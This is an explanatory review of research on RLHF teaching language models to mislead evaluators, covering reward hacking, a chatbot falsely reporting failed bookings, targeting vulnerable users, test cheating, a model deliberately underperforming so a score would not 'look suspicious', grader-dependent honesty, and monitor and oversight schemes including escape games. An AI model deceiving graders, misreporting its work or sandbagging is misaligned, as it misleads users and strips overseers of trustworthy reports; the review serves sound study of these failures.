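The training reward was computed automatically rather than supplied by these people. For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models in separate runs. They fitted one to earlier human judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's results correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts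 correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their outputs more often:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
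| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the problems that a model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The trained models' errors were harder to catch. When answering questions, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the starting model's more readable program passed 58.3%.

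As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. They also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

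### What the reward model and the policy were missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later questioned whether this was ordinary RLHF. They had set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. When the researchers reran the original code, each trained policy gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

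The critics then repeated the run with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model whose context window fits the whole passage, had it reason in writing before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose with the proxy reward, from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall.

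Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking they saw when they reran the original code. Their last run does not support such a strong claim, because putting the flaw back did not bring back the decline in accuracy. It also leaves open whether that model had become more misleading, because they did not repeat the original study's test with human judges. In that test, people approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat.

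They did not rerun the programming task either. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

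The LessWrong version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that popular training software often shortens prompts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point has some merit, since a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of partial observability. But in Lang and colleagues' theory, the policy has access to everything the evaluator cannot observe. In the question-answering runs, the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer, so these runs show a model learning to persuade when it had little chance to learn to be right. The programming runs are better evidence for the theory, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward did not measure most of what made a program correct.

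### A failed booking that the user cannot see

Developers can also train chatbots on ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training.

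In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user should travel, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

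This is deceptive inflation, like the hidden CUDA failure in Lang and colleagues' example, except that the chatbot wrote a false report instead of only suppressing an error message.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o mini read the training conversations and remove any that it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to recognize as harmful. Mixing in standard safety examples also had little effect on harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

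In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details about their character and past behavior. It encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not differ from the starting model's.

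Evaluators who check a random sample of conversations could miss such rare behavior. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and an evaluator who read all 100 in full would then find nothing wrong.

The study's main weakness is that no real person rated the chatbot. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and their instructions to the simulated users determined which answers earned approval. The results show that models can learn to find and exploit ratings that reward harmful answers, but not how often real users give such ratings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect is not limited to one model.

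Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, by contrast, can reveal what that user wants to hear.

### Rating advice before and after the consequences

*RLHS* tested, mainly with a shopping assistant, how much it matters that users often rate advice before they see its results. The assistant could look up eight features of each of three products, while the customer could see at most the price. A 70-billion-parameter language model played the customer and produced the training data by comparing pairs of conversations.

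In one version, the simulated customer judged the conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned how the purchase turned out, for instance whether a television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

The researchers based true reward on what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. When the assistant was trained on immediate judgments, customer satisfaction rose steadily while average true reward fell below zero.

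The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained assistants in ten scenarios. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| When the simulated customer judged during training | First rating | Second rating | True reward | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
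| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After learning the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. People took part only in this final test, not in training, and the assistants gave them prewritten replies. The remedy was also tested on an easy task. The simulated outcome revealed the fact that mostly determined the score, and the researchers knew that fact because they had made up the products. With real medical or financial advice, someone would have to predict the outcome or wait for it.

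Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether RLHF had made the assistant's beliefs about the products less accurate or its claims less faithful to those beliefs. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

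To estimate what the model believed, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. After RLHF, its claims to customers followed these estimates much less closely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

Some definitions of deception depend on the system's own beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) do not require intent, but they require the listener's belief to differ from the system's. The cases where the assistant knew that the feature was missing fit that definition best. Multiple-choice answers are an imperfect measure of the assistant's beliefs, because training can change those answers too. A further limitation is that another language model classified the assistant's claims.

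### Program-run tests as evaluators

Automatic tests avoid the errors that haste and flattery cause in human evaluation, but they too check only part of what a policy did. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that stores the three correct results passes without being able to sort. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that in mathematics, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

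More capable models can also try to find out what the tests contain. In 2026, the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. That rate includes only the cheating METR noticed, and it does not show which part of training produced the behavior.

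Training on tests that can be cheated may also affect a model's behavior elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tests in the company's own training environments later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute, using publicly available models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

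The researchers gave the models competitive programming problems in an environment with three loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents that the researchers had trained them on beforehand. The two Olmo models learned to exploit them, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

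Cheating was therefore easy to reproduce, but its wider effects were inconsistent. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one of the most affected, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six evaluations. Most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%, while the other five averaged about 2%. In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, most models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

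The synthetic documents may also have contributed, since training on them raised the misalignment score in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. The mixed results from Golechha and colleagues show that a model can learn to cheat on tests without becoming broadly misaligned. They do not refute the original finding, because the team could not copy Anthropic's models or training environments exactly.

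The usual KL penalty may have made some cheating harder to notice. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, a stronger penalty was associated with more cases in which the written reasoning showed an honest attempt to solve the problem but the model cheated in its submission. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed those cases.

### Does the model act on what it thinks the grader wants?

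A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator by trial and error, without representing the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for something more specific, which they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards, so changing those beliefs should change its behavior.

Researchers studied several snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe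 what the grader and users want but never how AI systems behave, so that the model has no behavior to imitate.

The researchers had first tried to instill a single belief at a time. That did not work, because models that learned what one party wanted assumed that the others wanted it too. Setting two parties against each other forces a choice. If $p_1$ is how often the model shows a behavior when it believes the grader rewards it, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards the opposite, the grader's influence is

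$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader, and zero means that the belief makes no difference.

Across 14 coding evaluations and three harmless choices of style, the model tended to favor the grader over other parties more strongly as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone. But later snapshots of the model may have been better at applying what the documents taught them, which would strengthen any existing preference for the grader without creating one between the other parties.

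In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time under the first set and 9% under the second, so $\Delta$ is 4.2. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, and $\Delta$ is 0.7.

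The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behavior came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early result is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general.

The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes the same pattern in a second evaluation, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. It also reports that, to check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The researchers also applied the method to a version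 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ was 86 percentage points for that version and 33 for the original.

All the o3 snapshots came from a single training run, and none was the version OpenAI released. The experiment also did not hide anything from an evaluator, but it shows that a model's honesty can depend on whether it believes honesty is being graded. Such a model could pass an honesty test and still deceive an evaluator who cannot check its work. Højmark and colleagues point out that retraining may not remove this tendency, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty.

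### Reports on deployed models

Researchers can rarely retrain a commercial model with a different reward, so evidence about deployed systems comes mostly from developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI listed several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because it made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the new signal contributed. Chandna and colleagues, despite their doubts about the 2024 experiment, accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

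Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain more direct evidence that models take their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues summarize three of them. In one episode, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who saw only the score would have seen an ordinary result. This single episode shows that such behavior can happen, but not how often.

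Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone does not imply cheating, since a model may know it is being graded and still do the task properly.

Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned in training. This is evidence that the representation helped the model earn reward, though some of that reward may have been for good work.

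Showing that a particular reward caused a behavior requires training runs that differ only in that reward. Wen and colleagues' 2024 study and its replication by Golechha and colleagues both included such comparisons. Developers investigating an incident after release may not have one. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer production models and suspected that improved training environments were responsible. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

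## Does help from AI assistants make the evaluator accurate enough?

AI assistants often make evaluators more accurate, but experiments have not shown that the help is enough for the recursive proposal to work. People tend to accept an assistant's mistakes along with its help, and in some studies they did no better than the assistant alone. Assistants have done best when they only had to point out something hidden, such as a forbidden action in a log.

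An evaluator can fall short in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of help. The evaluator may not see what happened, as when the agent installing CUDA discards its error messages. An assistant could read the commands and report the failure. The evaluator may see everything but not understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof that the evaluator isn't competent to check, where an assistant would have to explain the steps or find the gap. Or the evaluator may be able to judge any part of the work but lack the time to check it all, as with a long novel that an assistant could summarize. Lang and Forré also mention that people who know exactly what a policy did may still be unable to put a number on how much they value it, a difficulty that none of this help removes.

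An evaluator can have all the relevant information and still misjudge an answer. In one test by Li and colleagues, the policy plays a professional whose private work log records a misdeed. For example, a software engineer has left backdoors in a client's code, and the client asks why the website was hacked. The reward model received the whole record, including the log, but could still give high scores to answers that hid the truth. Three policies trained against this reward model had average deception rates of 31%, 77% and 93%.

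### Early experiments

The first tests of assistance mostly addressed the evaluator's lack of time. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize short passages of a book, then summarize those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. A person could judge each summary by comparing it with the passage or summaries it was based on, rather than with the whole book. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

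OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese et al., 2024) wrote critiques of computer code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

A 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues had looked more encouraging, because people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. The participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

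That strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person copies the model on every question they don't know, the pair scores 76%. But if the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair scores no higher than the model, so this advantage shrinks as models improve.

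### Assisted people compared with the assistant alone

Recchia and colleagues designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A language model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and could ask the model anything.

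People got 55% right before talking with the model and 71% afterwards, compared with 75% for the model. The conversation moved them toward the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. On average, it multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more from before to after the conversation. The arguments did help on questions the model answered wrongly. In a second study, people checked a model's answers by searching the web and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

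Such feedback can be worse for training than its accuracy suggests. An evaluator who approved every answer in the first study would have been right 75% of the time while rewarding every mistake the model made. To correct a policy, the evaluator has to recognize the policy's mistakes.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a better way to divide the work. Their task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of judgments that agreed served as its confidence. The AI rater was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people:

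| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Of nine kinds of assistance compared on the 280 sentences, only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations but hid the AI rater's reasoning and verdict. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better on sentences the AI rater had judged correctly and worse on the others, so the overall gain was not significant. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance but didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

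Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that included earlier participants. In a still later round, unassisted people scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. In that round, seeing the evidence no longer improved people's accuracy, and seeing the AI rater's verdict and confidence reduced it.

This division of work also leaves the AI rater's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published percentages imply about 125 of them among the other 1,638 sentences, so even perfect human judgment on the 280 would raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. A policy trained against this combined evaluator could learn to produce more sentences of the kind the AI rater confidently misjudges.

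Sharing one assistant can also make people's errors more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four people may have agreed more closely because the critique helped them or because it anchored them to one view, and four ratings of one paper are too few to tell which. If it anchored them, a majority vote would do little to remove the error.

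### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li and colleagues trained an assistant to expose what the evaluator misses. An agent does a task and earns a reward for the outcome. A second model, the *monitor*, then reads the full record of what the agent did. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, which must quote the deceptive behavior and the evidence, and explain how the two are connected.

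A *verifier*, a third model that does not change during training, evaluates the monitor's claim. If the claim is an accusation, a program first checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier then assesses whether they support the accusation. If they do, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

In the theory, a perfect verifier gives the monitor $+c$ for correctly exposing deception, $0$ for correctly reporting no problem, and $-c$ for anything else. A correct report therefore always scores at least $c$ more than an incorrect one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which the real verifier's average score for any claim about any record differs from the perfect score. In the worst case, it scores the correct report $\varepsilon$ too low and the incorrect one $\varepsilon$ too high, which leaves a margin of

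$$c - 2\varepsilon.$$

The margin is positive if $\varepsilon < c/2$, and the monitor then does best by reporting correctly. Suppose $c = 1$ and the agent has behaved honestly. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a report of no problem scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation scores at most −0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a report of no problem could score −0.6 and a false accusation −0.4, so training could teach the monitor to invent accusations.

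Two further assumptions extend the result from the monitor to the agent. At least one policy with the highest possible true return must be honest, and the penalty for deception must exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium of the game has an accurate monitor and an honest agent.

But the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do the task as well as possible. The agent's reward still comes from an evaluator who sees only the outcome, so the agent will favor the honest policy that looks best. Overjustification therefore remains possible. In the NumPy example, verbose logging lowers true reward without deceiving anyone.

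Checking whether a real verifier meets the condition is also hard. The main verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrongly rejected 8.8% of valid claims and wrongly approved 1.9% of invalid ones. Li and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at $0.18c$, twice the larger rate, because a wrong rejection changes the score from $+c$ to $-c$. This estimate is an average over cases, but the theorem requires an upper bound that holds in every case. If the verifier always rejects correct accusations about one rare kind of deception, $\varepsilon$ is $2c$ and the guarantee fails, however low the average. Training could then push the agent toward that kind of deception.

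The experiments went well. In one, agents answered questions by searching the web and also had access to a lookup tool that gave the correct answer but that the instructions did not authorize them to use. The table shows how often they answered correctly without the tool, followed by how often they used it:

| Agent | Rewarded for the outcome only | With an untrained monitor | With a trained monitor |
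|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0% / 99.7% | 21.3% / 48.0% | 38.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0% / 99.9% | 0.0% / 97.3% | 46.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0% / 100.0% | 37.6% / 24.8% | 47.4% / 0.0% |

The untrained monitor had the same instructions and verifier but did not learn as the agent changed. In a shopping task with two forbidden tools, agents with a trained monitor completed 67% to 86% of purchases correctly without using either tool. In the role-playing test, deception fell to between 6% and 9%. A 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well on the 8-billion-parameter agent as a monitor of the agent's size.

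These results are good evidence that an assistant can make up for what an evaluator doesn't see, but they provide less evidence about work that the evaluator cannot understand. A much weaker model can find the violation because the record includes the name of the forbidden tool and the rule against it, and the work log contains a plain description of the misdeed. Finding a subtle error in a long proof would be a harder test.

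### Errors over several levels

None of these experiments trained a long chain of assistants. Li and colleagues completed one step by training a monitor and using it to train an agent, but they did not use that agent to help judge a third system. The 2021 work on books had several levels of summaries, and people judged the higher ones against model-written summaries of the parts. But a single model wrote them all, so the experiment did not test whether one system can help people judge a more capable successor.

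Without such a test, the open question from 2018 about accumulating errors remains. The toy calculation used earlier to illustrate it follows a simple recurrence. Let $e_k$ be the error rate at level $k$. Each level adds new error $a$ and passes on a fraction $b$ of the error it inherits:

$$e_k = a + b\,e_{k-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_k = a\,\frac{1 - b^k}{1 - b} \quad \text{if } e_0 = 0 \text{ and } b \neq 1.$$

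If $b$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $a/(1-b)$. If $b$ is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until nearly every judgment is wrong. Even when $b$ is below 1, the limit can be too high. With $a$ at 1%, it is 10% for $b = 0.9$ and 20% for $b = 0.95$, and keeping it below 3% requires $b$ to be below two thirds.

The fact-checking study gives rough values for one part of a level, the step from assistant to person. People who saw only the evidence were wrong on 20.7% of the sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly and 36.0% of those it had misjudged. That makes $a$ about 21% and $b$ about 0.15. Some of the difference arises because the misjudged sentences were also harder for people without help. At this step, people passed on little of the assistant's error but added a lot of their own.

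The other part is the step from the person's judgments to the next policy. Optimizing against a reward model in this step can multiply the reward model's errors, so $b$ for the whole level could exceed 1 even if people corrected most of their assistant's mistakes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the chance that a whole chain succeeds. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

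$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then measured how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, using its Chatbot Arena rating as the measure of ability. In the chain of oversight, an overseer that wins against a slightly stronger system can trust that system to oversee the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

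Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role. Against a system 400 points more capable, the advantage shrinks to 200 and a single step succeeds 76% of the time. One intermediate system splits this into two steps, each with a 400-point advantage and a 91% chance of success, so both succeed 83% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 80%. If the overseer has no initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

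For a 400-point gap in general ability, and with the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

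The debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The chances of success generally fall as the gap widens. But the researchers measured only single steps and calculated the rest by treating the steps as independent. They also told the models to behave adversarially instead of training them to. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real training, though the calculation shows why adding levels doesn't always help.

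### Is evaluation still easier than generation?

Recursion also depends on the 2018 assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike has continued to defend this assumption while narrowing what it has to cover. In a December 2022 post reproduced on Longterm Wiki, he gave it as one of five reasons for optimism. Another was the more modest goal of aligning a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. As AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes, OpenAI then set up a team to build such an automated researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. People would then have to judge alignment research, rather than everything a superintelligent system might do.

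In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Leike claimed that evaluation is easier than generation for academic research, including alignment research. Encryption came up in the discussion as a counterexample, because encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Such cases show that the assumption doesn't always hold, but the 2018 paper claimed it only for "many tasks".

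The same paper used peer review as an example, since reviewers routinely assess research that took far more work to produce. But the ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8 for a single paper show that these judgments can be unreliable. Training requires judgments accurate enough to withstand optimization, and a task can be too hard to evaluate that well even if evaluating it is easier than performing it.

The comparison with NP problems has a similar weakness. A proposed round trip through a network is easy to check because the trip itself is proof that it works. A program comes with no such proof that it is free of backdoors, so the evaluator has to rule out every possible flaw, and someone hiding one succeeds if nobody finds it.

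In the recursive approach, an assistant searches for flaws so that the evaluator only has to check the ones it reports. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends this idea with the hypothesis that criticizing a critique is easier than writing one, which its experiments with people and AI systems supported. But when the assistant reports no flaws, that report is only as reliable as its search. In Li and colleagues' game, the verifier can check an accusation by reading a few quotations, but to check a report of no problem, it has to look for a missed violation itself.

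Leike and colleagues expected explanations to make yes-or-no answers easier to judge, but newer experiments cast doubt on this. Recchia and colleagues used two-choice questions and let people ask for as much explanation as they wanted, but people still did worse than the model. In the fact-checking study, the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right and misled them when it was wrong. Quotations that people could check for themselves worked better, so the form of the explanation seems to matter a lot.

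Jain and colleagues give several reasons not to let an AI rater judge alone, even if it is more accurate than people: it may fail unexpectedly on some problems, people's values change, and a future system might deliberately sabotage its ratings.

People could also check something smaller than the work itself. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when reviewers can no longer judge every change to a program, they should judge the decisions and specifications that each change must satisfy. There are far fewer of these, and they are shorter and change less often. The authors present this as an opinion. For it to work, the specifications would have to include everything that matters, and the automatic check of each change against them would have to be reliable.

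Leike himself does not consider the matter settled. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he warns that even a solvable problem remains unsolved until people do the work.
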